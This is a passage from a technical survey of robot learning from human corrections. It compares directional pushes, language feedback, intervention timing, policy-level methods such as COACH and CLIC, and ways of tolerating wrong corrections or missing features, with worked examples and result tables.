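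When someone pushes the arm, the robot records a whole path. Wang and colleagues extract three things from it: where the person grips the arm, how fast and in which direction they first move it, and where they let go. A designer who wants a single direction has to choose between the initial movement and the line from grip to release, which differ if the hand follows a curve. In their experiment, an arm put blocks into holes, and people usually let go of it very close to the hole they wanted, so the release point alone was nearly enough to identify the goal. Keeping only the direction of such a push loses a lot of information.

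### Directions in words

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, had people watch one motion and type a comparison, such as "move farther from the stove". The robot first has to learn what such phrases mean. The researchers collected pairs of trajectories, each with a phrase describing how they differ. They then trained two neural networks, one that turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ and one that turns a phrase into a list ψ of the same length. Training minimises

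−log σ(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))

where A and B are the two trajectories and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This makes ψ point from A towards B. The phrase only describes the difference, so "faster" is the right label for a faster trajectory even if nobody wants it. A second term keeps the length of ψ close to 1, so a phrase provides a direction and hardly any size.

To learn what a user wants, the robot imagines an improved trajectory at φ + ψ and trains a reward to prefer it to the original. If the reward is a weighted sum w·φ, the original trajectory cancels out, and the condition is simply

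w·ψ > 0

A direction such as "farther from the stove" rules out some of the possible reward weights, and it rules out the same ones whether the robot was 5 cm or 50 cm away. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, so in their method the starting point can matter.

The robot also learns from the person's choice of topic. A user who mentions the stove could have commented on speed or height, so the robot assumes that moving away from the stove would help more than the changes other phrases describe. If the objective is a weighted sum, this assumption adds comparisons between the weights. In simulation, using both kinds of evidence worked better than using either one.

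Translation introduces its own errors. For trajectories and phrases that the networks had not seen in training, the direction had the right sign 84.9% of the time in one simulated setting and 82.9% in the other, so roughly one direction in six was wrong even without human error. Yang and colleagues' robot can recover from these errors because it adjusts its reward gradually, but a robot that permanently discards weights could not.

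Ten people then taught a real arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Over 20 rounds, they rated the learned behaviour higher when they taught with phrases than with preference comparisons, and they answered 11.3% faster with phrases even though they had to type them. Ratings of the phrase-taught robot dipped between the fifth and tenth rounds, which may be noise in such a small group. The phrase method needed 321 recorded trajectories and 496 phrases before anyone could use it, and it works only for feedback about objects in that data.

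### Directions in inputs and directions in features

A push gives the robot a direction in its control inputs, while an instruction such as "farther from the laptop" gives a direction in a feature. The instruction constrains the weights more clearly but is easier to misread.

Suppose a robot carries a cup past a laptop and has one weight for height and one for closeness to the laptop. It guesses that both are 1. A small push away from the laptop reduces closeness at a rate of 2. It also raises the cup at a rate of 1 and, by taking the cup off its route, increases the fixed final charge at a rate of 1. The push therefore gives

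θ_height − 2θ_close + 1 < 0

This mixes both weights, and the guess lies on the boundary as usual.

The phrase "farther from the laptop" involves only θ_close, and the robot can interpret it in two ways. The cautious interpretation is that the person minds the robot being close to the laptop, so θ_close > 0. This is almost certainly true, but a robot that already assumed it learns nothing. The bolder interpretation is that the person minds closeness more than the robot estimated, so θ_close > 1.

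The bolder interpretation can be wrong even if the person speaks sensibly. Someone with the weights (0.4, 0.8) would want the cup further from the laptop, since 0.4 − 1.6 + 1 = −0.2. But the robot's weight on closeness is already too high, and it stays near the laptop mainly because it overestimates how much the person minds height. If it concludes that θ_close > 1, it rules out the person's weights, while the cut from the push keeps them.

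### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues propose environment edits, which isolate a feature physically. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves the objects around it, until the motion becomes acceptable. In the example above, moving the laptop away changes how close the cup comes to it, but not the cup's height or route. This gives the constraint θ_close > 0, the cautious interpretation of the phrase.

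An edit can therefore show which object matters, but not how much. Its boundary usually misses the robot's current guess, so it may remove no weights. As future work, Ngui and colleagues suggest that a person could stop at the exact point where the motion becomes acceptable, which would show how the preference trades off against the cost of moving.

They tested their method on a scene with a cup next to the laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the feedback consisted of robot motions, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the feedback consisted of laptop motions instead, a model that used each object's position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right area, while two other versions of their model learned too wide an area.

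The researchers made all of these edits themselves, so we don't know whether ordinary users would find this natural. Edits also can't show everything. Moving a laptop, for example, doesn't show how fast the arm should go. Some edits are also impractical outside the virtual scenes that Ngui and colleagues use, since nobody can slide the stove aside in a real kitchen.

### Sentences that carry more than a direction

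A direction can only adjust features the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, uses language to change the list of features. Its system, FLEX, passes each typed correction to a language model. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds distance to the laptop as a feature and writes the code that measures it. It then broadens the feature to all electronics and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a bowl. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations.

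In seven simulated navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible motion. A method that could only add features scored 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden one. Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm to convey a preference the researchers had chosen, and they rated FLEX above the add-only method for understanding what they meant.

From "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX extracts only that the laptop matters and discards what "even further" implies about the weight, which is the information the directional method would use. The two approaches could work well together, with a sentence identifying the feature and a push constraining its weight. *OopsieRecover* (2026) similarly combines physical and verbal feedback. The person takes over the robot and describes what it should have done, and a vision-language model searches for explanations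 that fit both. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots made 61.0% progress on their tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections that include size and timing as well as direction. Its system, CorrectVLA, works with vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. A person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts an axis (vertical), a sign (down), a size ("more") and a time window from the sentence. The robot then adds a short downward nudge to its actions during that window every time it attempts the task.

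After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it picked up and placed an object in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions. With corrections, it succeeded in all 30. With a new object, corrections raised the number of successes from 2 to 24. But every attempt at two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, failed with or without a correction. In simulation, more than 70% of the instructions that the models failed involved the wrong object or the wrong plan, and a person can't use a nudge to specify a different object, such as another bowl.

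Kwon and colleagues argue that the person mainly contributes a sense of how far and when to move. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small language model, the same videos, and it wrote the same kind of corrections but fixed none of the failures. This shows the limits of one small model with a simple prompt, but it doesn't show that a correction has to say how far to move. They wrote all the human corrections themselves and didn't test a version that left out how far to move.

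Applying the same correction to every run can also do harm. When one correction was applied to all 50 runs of a microwave task, it fixed five of the nine failures but caused eight of the 41 successful runs to fail. The robot learns nothing from the sentence used to correct it, so every new table height or camera position may need another sentence.

### What the moment of stepping in adds

The directional method uses the time of a push to work out which later states the push would change. It does not use the person's choice to step in at that moment rather than earlier.

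In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether this choice carries information. They used data from 120 participants, who each supervised a robot arm through 64 block placements. Participants made 3,585 corrections over 7,435 trials. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following prepared motions, some of which led to the wrong place.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict when a person with a given goal would step in, based on properties of the robot's motion such as how smooth it was and how directly it headed for the goal. The robot can then use the time when a person steps in to infer their goal. If a person who wanted the red hole would probably have stepped in at about that time, and a person who wanted the blue hole would not, the red hole is more likely to be the goal.

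Combining the correction's timing with the grip position and initial movement gave a better estimate of the goal than either source alone, as long as the correction came within the first 90% of the motion. When later corrections were included, timing made the estimate worse. Timing also added nothing once the estimate included where the person let go, so it is mainly useful when the robot has to respond before the person has finished pushing.

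Many participants waited until the end of the motion to intervene, which limits what a robot can learn by updating during a task. People also intervened for reasons besides inefficient motion. A network that used only efficiency, a common assumption in earlier work, predicted interventions less accurately than one that used all seven properties.

In November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald took 876 corrections from the same data and turned them into preferences. For behaviour after the intervention, they assumed that the person's motion was better than what the robot had planned, either overall or at each of 30 matching points. For behaviour before the intervention, one version assumed that the person judged each moment of the robot's motion to be worse than the one before. They used each set of preferences to train a value function, which gives better behaviour a higher score.

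The table gives average errors from the model selection stage. The error in the goal measures how far the robot's estimate is from the true goal, with 0 being perfect. The last column gives the error in predicting when the person would step in.

| Preferences used | Goal error, weighted sum | Goal error, neural network | Timing error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| After: whole motion | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
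| After: point by point | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steadily worse | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 s |

Behaviour after the intervention was most informative about the goal, and behaviour before it was most informative about when people would step in. A model with a separate value function for each predicted both well, including for people whose corrections were not in its training data. No robot has yet used these value functions to plan its motion.

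The directional method depends on weighted sums, so their poor results matter here. The results suggest that a short list of features can miss much of what people respond to. They don't show that a weighted sum would fail as a planning objective, because inferring a goal is a different problem and other features might have worked better.

### Changing the policy with "more" and "less"

A robot can also use directions to change its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into an action, without estimating an objective. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar developed COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) to do this. *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback* describes how non-experts watch the robot and signal only whether an action should increase or decrease.

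Each signal h is +1 for "more" or −1 for "less", and the robot changes its action by α·h·e. The designer fixes the size e in advance. The factor α depends on H, the robot's running prediction of the person's advice in similar situations. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) sets out the rule, which for a single recurring situation becomes

H_new = H + β·(h − H), with α = |H_new|

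If β is 0.5 and H starts at 0, the first "more" raises H to 0.5 and a second raises it to 0.75. If the person then says "less", H drops to −0.125. The robot's three steps are therefore 50%, 75% and 12.5% of e. The steps grow while the advice is consistent and shrink when it reverses, so COACH can infer a suitable step size from a series of directions alone.

*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended this to neural networks with D-COACH, which stores past corrections and trains on them again. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Action Labels to Sets* that training on old corrections can undo later learning. Suppose the robot carries the cup at 5 cm, the person says "more", and the robot stores 6 cm as the correct answer. Once the robot has learned to carry the cup at 8 cm, training on the old answer pulls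 it back toward 6 cm.

### Marking a set of better actions

Li and colleagues' solution, CLIC, uses each correction to define a set of actions that contains a good one. In its simplest form, the set contains every action closer to the suggested action than to the robot's own. If a person says "more" when the robot is at 5 cm, and the nominal step is 1 cm, the suggested height is 6 cm and the set is all heights above 5.5 cm. That set still contains a good height when the robot reaches 8 cm, so the robot can keep using old corrections.

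The nominal step can still cause a small over-correction. If the robot is at 8 cm and the person wants 8.3 cm, "more" would keep only heights above 8.5 cm and exclude the one the person wants. CLIC has a setting that moves the boundary back towards the robot's own action. With several inputs, another setting narrows the set to a cone around the person's direction, which removes more actions but requires the person to give a more accurate direction.

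CLIC's sets are similar to Jin and colleagues' cuts, but they remove actions in a particular situation instead of weights. The cuts require the push to lower the cost, while the sets require the best action to lie roughly in the direction of the push. A push can meet the first requirement but not the second. Suppose the cost of two inputs is u₁² + 25u₂², which is lowest at (0, 0), and the robot chooses (5, 1). A push that increases u₁ and decreases u₂ by the same small amount lowers the cost, because u₂ matters much more. But it points away from (0, 0), so CLIC's set would exclude the best action. CLIC may still recover, since its soft boundaries only make excluded actions less likely.

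Li and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated manipulation tasks, with a program as a teacher that gave only directions. The table shows success rates after training.

| Task | D-COACH | CLIC, simple policy | CLIC, flexible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Square | 24% | 7% | 94% |
| Picking up a can | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Lifting with two arms | 12% | 92% | 96% |
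| Average | 39% | 65% | 93% |

The simple policy always centres on one preferred action, while the flexible policy can represent several good actions at once. Part of CLIC's improvement over D-COACH therefore comes from using the flexible policy. With the simple policy, CLIC did worse than D-COACH on one task.

The same experiments suggest using the size of a correction only when the teacher actually provides it. One version of CLIC relies on size to draw a ball around the suggested action. When the teacher's sizes were right but its directions were off by 45 degrees, this version succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the version that uses cones. When the teacher gave only directions and the designer's nominal step was used as the size, the ball version failed every time.

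*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later extended the idea to diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The method uses demonstrations and full takeovers, so the radius of its balls depends on how far the person's action was from the robot's.

### Leaving the final adjustment to a reward

Singh and colleagues' method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), uses even less input from the person. It leaves the robot's trained policy unchanged and learns a small adjustment to add to it. An operator corrected the robot during about eight to ten attempts at each task. ARC uses these corrections to learn when to adjust and which combinations of joints to use. The robot then tries adjustments by itself, and reinforcement learning selects the ones that earn the most reward for completing the task.

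ARC learns when to adjust by training a detector on the five time steps just before each correction. This detector switched on in all ten unassisted runs, while one trained on moments when the person was already moving the arm never switched on.

ARC ignores the sign of a correction. It finds the main axes along which the operator moved the joints, and these would be the same if every correction were reversed. The robot then explores both ways along each axis. The operator therefore only has to show which joint movements matter, and can get their direction wrong without harming the result.

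Across three precision tasks, ARC raised the number of successes from 12 to 27 out of 36 attempts. A network that imitated the operator's corrections succeeded in 11, no better than the original policy. Some of that difference could come from ARC's smaller search space, because the imitator could adjust all seven joints freely. But even when Singh and colleagues restricted an imitator to the same axes, its adjustments along the main axis for one task had the same direction as ARC's in only 38% of the cases where the adjustment was not trivially small. They did not report how often this restricted imitator completed the task.

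ARC needs a measurable reward, such as whether a marker ended up in its groove. No such reward exists for how high a particular person likes their cup carried. The robot can learn that preference only from the person's corrections, and ARC would discard the most important part of them.

### What the robot loses without an objective

Working directly on the policy saves people from writing down features or a model of the robot's dynamics, and it saves the robot from solving a planning problem after each correction. Li and colleagues add that weighted sums of features may work poorly on complex tasks. This is a serious objection to the directional method, which nobody has tested on anything like lifting an object with two arms.

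Learning a policy takes much more feedback than learning a handful of weights. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the program could correct the robot at every other time step, and CLIC with the flexible policy took about 43,000 time steps on average to approach its final success rate. Jin and colleagues' volunteers needed three or four corrections. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the main reason for the gap is that the same weights apply in every situation, while a policy has to learn what to do in each one, helped only by the network's ability to generalise.

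A policy also doesn't separate what the person wants from the circumstances they wanted it in. If someone raises the cup robot's tray, a robot that has the person's weights can calculate the new height they want. A policy has no weights to plan with, so the person may have to start again with "more".

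## Guarding against wrong corrections and missing features

In Jin and colleagues' directional method, each correction rules out some of the weights the robot is considering. If someone pushes the wrong way even once, the robot discards the weights that match the person's objective, and no later correction can bring them back. By contrast, a robot that adjusts its policy step by step can recover from a mistaken "more" when the person next says "less".

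### What one wrong push does

Suppose the cup robot starts with the guess (1, 0) and carries the cup at 5 cm. The person wants about 8.3 cm but presses the wrong key and pushes down. The robot records θ₁ + θ₂ > 1 instead of θ₁ + θ₂ < 1. The person's weights, (0.5, −0.5), add up to 0, so the robot removes them. All the remaining weights give planned heights below 5 cm. The person correctly pushes up on every later attempt, but the robot only approaches 5 cm and never passes it.

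The geometry does not reveal errors. Every boundary passes through the current guess, so each cut leaves some weights on the permitted side. The remaining set therefore never becomes empty, however badly the corrections contradict each other.

If each correction has an independent 5% chance of pointing the wrong way, the probability that the person's weights are still among the candidates is 81% after four corrections, about 36% (0.95²⁰) after 20, and only 6% after 55, the theoretical limit for the pendulum. Each extra correction is meant to make the estimate more precise, but it also adds a chance of ruling out the correct weights.

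The motion can still be nearly right after the robot loses the person's weights. If the person makes the same mistake when the cup is at 7.95 cm, the robot can never go above that height, but this is only 4 mm too low. The extra cost under the person's objective is 0.002, compared with 0.167 for a robot stuck at 5 cm. An early mistake is therefore much worse than a late one, although people are probably more likely to misjudge the direction when the motion is nearly right.

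This may help explain why Jin and colleagues' volunteers rarely failed with the directional method, since they gave few corrections and many different weights were good enough.

When Xie and colleagues used directional cuts to teach robots safety limits, they found that wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. In one failed drone game, the participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not fix the drone's motion afterwards.

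### Averaging several corrections

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average several corrections before making a cut. Their assumption then becomes

−∇J(u, θ*)·ā > 0

where ā is the average correction. Individual corrections can point uphill as long as the average points downhill. The person can give all the corrections during one run, at different moments, or the robot can repeat the same plan several times and collect corrections from each run.

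If all the corrections concern the same input at the same moment and have the same size, averaging amounts to a majority vote. With a 5% error rate, this gives:

| Corrections per cut | Chance of a wrong cut | Person's weights survive 20 cuts | Total corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% | 20 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 86% | 60 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 98% | 100 |

This protection requires people to make many more corrections. If the robot had waited for three corrections before each cut, Jin and colleagues' volunteers would have needed about 10 or 11 corrections in a successful round, nearly as many as with the magnitude method. Averaging also helps less when people make more mistakes. With a 20% error rate, three corrections per cut preserve the person's weights through 20 cuts only 11% of the time.

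Participants in the user study could press several keys during one attempt, but they may rarely have done so. In the two rounds that Jin and colleagues reported in detail, participants corrected seven attempts. They gave only one correction in six of those, so the robot had no others to average it with.

When corrections from different moments are averaged, the result depends on how steeply the cost changes at each moment, and not only on how many corrections are right, as it would in a vote. In the example of the robot that raises a cup in two moves, suppose the person's weights are 0.2 for height and 0.9 for effort. At the robot's first plan, an upward push lowers the person's cost at a rate of 0.36 during the first move but only 0.08 during the second. If the person correctly pushes up in the first move and mistakenly pushes down in the second, the average correction still lowers their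 cost, so the cut keeps their weights.

However, averaging correct pushes loses information. If both weights can lie between 0 and 2, the possible weights cover an area of 4. When the pushes in the two moves are both upward and correct, making a separate cut for each reduces that area to 1.5, while making a single cut from their average reduces it only to 2.

Averaging corrections can also make their size matter again. If two people nudge a robot arm up and a third shoves it down three times as hard, the average points down. The robot can prevent this by scaling every correction to the same length before averaging. Jin and colleagues' keyboard corrections didn't need scaling because every key press counted equally.

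Averaging corrections cannot fix a mistake that people make consistently. Someone who confuses clockwise with counterclockwise will give the same wrong correction every time.

Xie and colleagues' method also allows averaging, but wrong corrections still caused most of its failures. For future work, they suggest using statistics to screen out suspicious corrections before making a cut. They also suggest relaxing the inequality by a small allowance ε, so that a correction can point slightly uphill without removing the person's weights.

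After the mistaken downward push at 5 cm, the cup robot would keep the person's weights only if the allowance ε were greater than 1. But with an allowance that large, a correct upward push removes at most a quarter of the starting rectangle instead of half. An allowance is therefore better suited to small misjudgements than to pressing the wrong key. Using one also makes the size of a correction matter again, unless the robot scales all corrections to the same length.

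### Pushing towards different goals

Even a person who makes no mistakes can violate the assumption if there are two good ways to do the task. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle at y = 0, where y is the robot's sideways position. The person's cost is (y² − 1)², so passing on the right at y = 1 is as good as passing on the left at y = −1. The robot plans to pass slightly to the right, at y = 0.2, which is too close.

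A push to the right gives a valid cut, but a push to the left, towards the equally good route, first makes the motion worse, like dragging the cup across the laptop in the earlier example. This causes the robot to discard the person's weights.

Jin and colleagues require all corrections to aim for the same local minimum. This rules out switching sides, but it is stricter than necessary. Switching is harmless if the robot's plan has switched too, so a push to the left is valid when the robot is already on the left. The problem arises when the person pushes the robot back over the hump between the two sides.

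Averaging repeated corrections doesn't solve this problem. If the robot repeats its plan and the person pushes left once and right once, the two corrections cancel out and the robot learns nothing. If right is correct but the person pushes left twice and right once, the average points left and the robot still makes the wrong cut.

### Letting each candidate collect votes

A robot can also tolerate errors by keeping weights that disagree with some of the feedback. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to preference comparisons in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*. A comparison also makes a cut, because it rules out every objective that scores the rejected motion better. They prove that in the basic version of their method, one false answer permanently removes the person's true objective.

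The tolerant version works as follows:

1. The robot collects a batch of N comparisons.
2. Each candidate objective gets one vote for every comparison it agrees with.
3. The robot keeps the candidates with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down, where γ is the largest share of false answers that the designer expects in a batch.

If no batch contains more false answers than that, the true objective always gets enough votes to stay, and the robot doesn't need to identify which answers were false.

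Suppose the cup robot's owner answers three comparisons and gets the last one wrong. The table shows which answers agree with each of three candidate lists of weights, including the owner's own, (0.5, −0.5).

| Answer | (0.5, −0.5): 8.3 cm | (1, 0): 5 cm | (0, −1): 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm is better than 5 cm | agrees | disagrees | agrees |
| 10 cm is better than 14 cm | agrees | agrees | disagrees |
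| 4 cm is better than 7 cm (mistake) | disagrees | agrees | disagrees |
| Votes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the robot required all three votes, it would discard all three candidates. If it tolerates one error, it keeps the owner's weights, but it also keeps (1, 0) and needs a later batch to separate them. Tolerating errors therefore slows learning even when every answer is right.

The objectives in this work are neural networks instead of weighted sums, so the robot cannot describe the remaining set with a list of straight boundaries. It uses 16 networks as a sample of the set. After each batch, it adjusts the networks to better satisfy a smoothed version of the voting rule, then replaces any that fail the real vote with slightly altered copies of those that pass. It plans with the average of their scores. To avoid wasting questions, it asks only about pairs of motions on which at least five of the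 16 networks disagree with the rest.

### How well the votes worked

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged walker walk, getting a humanoid to stand up, turning a cube in a robot hand, turning a toy bunny in a robot hand, and making a four-legged robot stand on its back legs. A program answered the comparisons using a known reward, and the researchers reversed some of its answers at random. The baseline used the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, an existing method, which fits its networks to all the answers at once and has no special protection against wrong ones.

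The table gives average rewards over five runs, where higher is better. The second column shows what the planner achieved with the true reward.

| Task and method | True reward | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, baseline | 148.6 | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Cart-pole, batch cutting | 148.6 | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walker, baseline | 472.9 | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
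| Walker, batch cutting | 472.9 | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid, baseline | 210.1 | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Humanoid, batch cutting | 210.1 | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With 30% errors, the baseline lost 70% of its error-free reward on the cart-pole task, and batch cutting lost 19%. Batch cutting also did better on the other three tasks, with and without errors. On the four-legged robot, for instance, it scored −44 without errors and −76 with them, compared with −62 and −101 for the baseline. (The paper gives the error rate for these three tasks as 10% in one place and 20% in another.)

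The baseline averaged only three networks instead of 16, which could explain some of the difference. But the tolerance for errors seems to matter, because batch cutting did much worse when the researchers set γ to zero in a separate test on the walker with 20% errors.

In the main experiments, γ was set to the true error rate, which a real robot would not know. In the walker test, setting γ to 30% when the true rate was 20% did little harm, which suggests that a designer can guess somewhat too high.

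Real errors would also be less evenly spread. If the researchers reversed exactly two answers in every batch of ten, every batch stayed within a 20% tolerance. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about 32% of batches would have three or more errors and break the guarantee. People may also make most of their mistakes on particular comparisons, such as those between two equally bad motions.

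The method needed many comparisons. The cart-pole task used 50 batches of ten comparisons when every answer was correct and 80 batches when 20% were wrong, while the humanoid task used 100 and 150 batches. The paper's limit on the number of comparisons assumes that every answer is correct, so it does not apply to the version that tolerates errors.

### Using votes with directional corrections

These experiments used only preferences, but the voting rule would also work with directional corrections. Each correction gives an inequality, and a candidate list of weights would get one vote for each inequality it satisfied. The robot wouldn't need to search for informative questions, because the boundary of every correction already passes through its current guess.

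The batches would have to be much smaller or work differently, because ten corrections are more than most of Jin and colleagues' volunteers gave in a whole round. With three corrections to the same plan and a tolerance of one error, the robot would keep exactly half of the starting box. Any two points opposite each other across the centre split the three votes, so exactly one of them gets at least two. Halving the box this way is no faster than averaging three corrections before a cut.

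A better option might be to count votes over all the corrections so far, including those to different plans. The robot could keep every list of weights that agrees with at least 18 out of 20 corrections. With a 5% error rate, the person's weights would be kept 92% of the time, compared with 36% for hard cuts, and the person would not have to repeat any corrections. The remaining set would be larger, though, so the robot would need more than 20 corrections to reach the same precision.

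The robot would also need a new way to choose its guess. Hard cuts leave a convex set, in which the largest ellipsoid is easy to find, but the set of weights that satisfy at least 18 of 20 inequalities can have notches or even separate pieces. If there are few weights, the robot could sample from this set, much as Xie and colleagues do with networks. Jin and colleagues' upper bound on the number of corrections would no longer apply, however.

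### When no weights explain a correction

Voting assumes that the person's objective is among the candidates. If the robot lacks a feature that the person cares about, even perfectly accurate corrections can mislead it. Suppose a robot arm's only feature is its distance from the table, and someone tilts its hand to keep a mug upright. The push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot infers that the person wants it lower.

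Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features can explain what the person did. They start from the usual assumption that people are noisily rational:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−κ · cost)

If κ is zero, the model predicts that the person acts at random, and if κ is very large, that they act almost perfectly. Researchers usually fix κ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the weights and treat it as the robot's confidence in its explanation of the person's behaviour. Doubling all the weights and halving κ would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, so they fix the norm of the weight vector at 1.

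One example uses demonstrations for a robot arm whose features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept a cup close to the table, the robot found the right weights with high confidence. When the demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, a distance that was not among the features, the robot assigned about equal probability to all the weights and had low confidence in every one.

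This calculation is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change. Its estimate of κ is

κ = k / (2λ · (‖a‖² − ‖a_min‖²))

where a is the actual push, a_min is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of inputs and λ is how much the person minds effort. A push that wastes little effort gets a high value.

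Suppose the robot's only feature is height, the push has two components, and λ is 1. Someone pushes down with a force of 2 and sideways with 0.5. A downward push of 2 alone would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in squared size is 0.25 and κ is 4. If they instead push down with 0.5 and sideways with 2, the difference is 4 and κ is 0.25, so they were probably trying to correct something other than height.

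The robot converts κ into a probability that its features explain the push, using examples from people whom the researchers had told what to correct. It does this separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident. It then scales down the usual magnitude update:

θ_new = θ_old − β · s · (φ(corrected) − φ(original))

β is still the step size, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends mainly on this probability. The robot learns as usual when s is 1 and ignores the push when s is 0. In the mug example, a robot that always used the full update learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate, while the robot with the confidence estimate kept a smooth path.

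*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the conference paper that introduced this approach, reports significantly less unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and no loss of performance with relevant ones. But the robot doesn't learn the missing feature, so if it ignores every push meant to correct the mug's angle, the mug stays tilted and the person has to keep pushing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone could stop and ask for clarification instead.

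A confidence estimate could be even more useful with hard cuts, because a wrong cut is permanent, while skipping a valid correction only delays learning slightly. The formula for κ uses the size of the push, but the ratio of ‖a_min‖² to ‖a‖² depends only on direction when the features respond in proportion to the push. The ratio is 0.94 for the mostly downward push and 0.06 for the mostly sideways one. It would work better with physical pushes than with a keyboard, which may not have a key for the most efficient direction.

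Low confidence can also mean that the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues point out the opposite error, where a robot may find a tolerable explanation for a correction that was about a missing feature and treat the mismatch as noise. This becomes more likely as the robot gets more features, because it has more ways to explain any single push.

### When the guess drifts to the edge

For the directional method, Xie and colleagues propose a test for a wrong starting box. They prove that if the box contains none of the weights the person would accept, the remaining set of weights shrinks onto the edge of the box. Once the robot has reached the maximum number of corrections, it checks whether its guess is very close to an edge. If so, it reports that its starting box is probably wrong.

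The reason is similar to the one behind the limit on the number of corrections. Valid cuts never remove any part of the ball of weights acceptable to the person, which here lies outside the box. If a point well inside the box also survived every cut, so would every point between it and the ball, because each cut has a straight boundary and any point between two permitted points is also permitted. Part of that surviving region would lie inside the box and have some volume, which would prevent the remaining volume from shrinking to zero, so only points on the edge of the box can survive.

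Xie and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum with a safety limit whose true weights were 0.6 and 1. They restricted both weights to between −1 and 0.8, which excluded the true value of the second. In the run they show, the guess moved steadily towards the edge of the allowed range, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction.

The pendulum had all the features it needed, and only the range of one weight was too small. An engineer could fix this by enlarging the box, but that would not help if a feature were missing. The proof also assumes that some weights outside the box fit all the corrections. If a feature is missing, there may be no weights anywhere that fit them all.

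### A mistake or a missing feature?

The boundary test cannot reliably distinguish a missing feature from a few wrong corrections. For example, suppose the cup robot's weights can lie anywhere in the original rectangle, which allows planned heights from 0 to 20 cm. In the missing-feature case, the person wants the cup to clear a vase on the table, but the robot has no feature for the vase.

| What is wrong | Where the guess ends up | Does the test raise an alarm? |
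|---|---|---|
| One wrong push at 5 cm, then only correct ones | near (1, 0), the centre | no |
| The person always confuses up and down | at the edge | yes |
| A vase makes the person want 12 cm | inside | no |
| A vase makes the person want 25 cm | at the edge | yes |
| The vase is there only on some days | inside | no |

When a vase requires the robot to carry a cup at 12 cm, the robot finds weights that produce this height, and the person stops correcting it. The problem appears only when someone removes the vase and the robot still carries the cup at 12 cm. No test based on these corrections could have revealed the problem, because the robot's weights fit all of them.

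The test can also raise a false alarm. In Jin and colleagues' games, the weights on squared features could not go below zero. Someone who doesn't care about such a feature has a true weight of zero, so a more accurate guess is also closer to the edge of the allowed range.

A more useful sign is a guess that settles well inside the box while the person keeps correcting the robot. By the same geometric argument, no ball of weights inside or outside the box can then fit all the corrections, so enlarging the box won't help. Either the person has made a mistake or their objective includes something the robot cannot represent.

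To find out which, the robot could replay a motion that the person corrected earlier. Someone who pressed the wrong key by accident will probably press the right one the second time, while someone who was worried about the vase will give the same correction again if the vase is still there. A person who always confuses the keys would also repeat the correction, so the robot might still have to ask why. Bobu and colleagues expect that robots will need much more feedback, and more varied feedback, to detect missing features, since each correction may be explainable on its own even when no single objective explains them all.

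## Learning safety limits from directions

Learning errors matter most when a robot is learning what it must never do. The objective in Jin and colleagues' method trades off every penalty against the others, so if the penalty for going around a shelf is high enough, the robot's best plan is to carry the cup into the shelf. Xie and colleagues adapted the method to teach a limit, which rules out some motions no matter how much they would improve the objective. In their version, Safe MPC alignment, the robot already knows its task objective, such as reaching a target with little effort, and the person teaches only the limit.

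Because the robots use model predictive control (MPC), they replan after every step, so a new limit takes effect almost immediately. In the pendulum test, each plan covers 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds.

### Joining the cost and the limit

The limit is a weighted sum of features, like the objective in earlier sections. A plan is safe if

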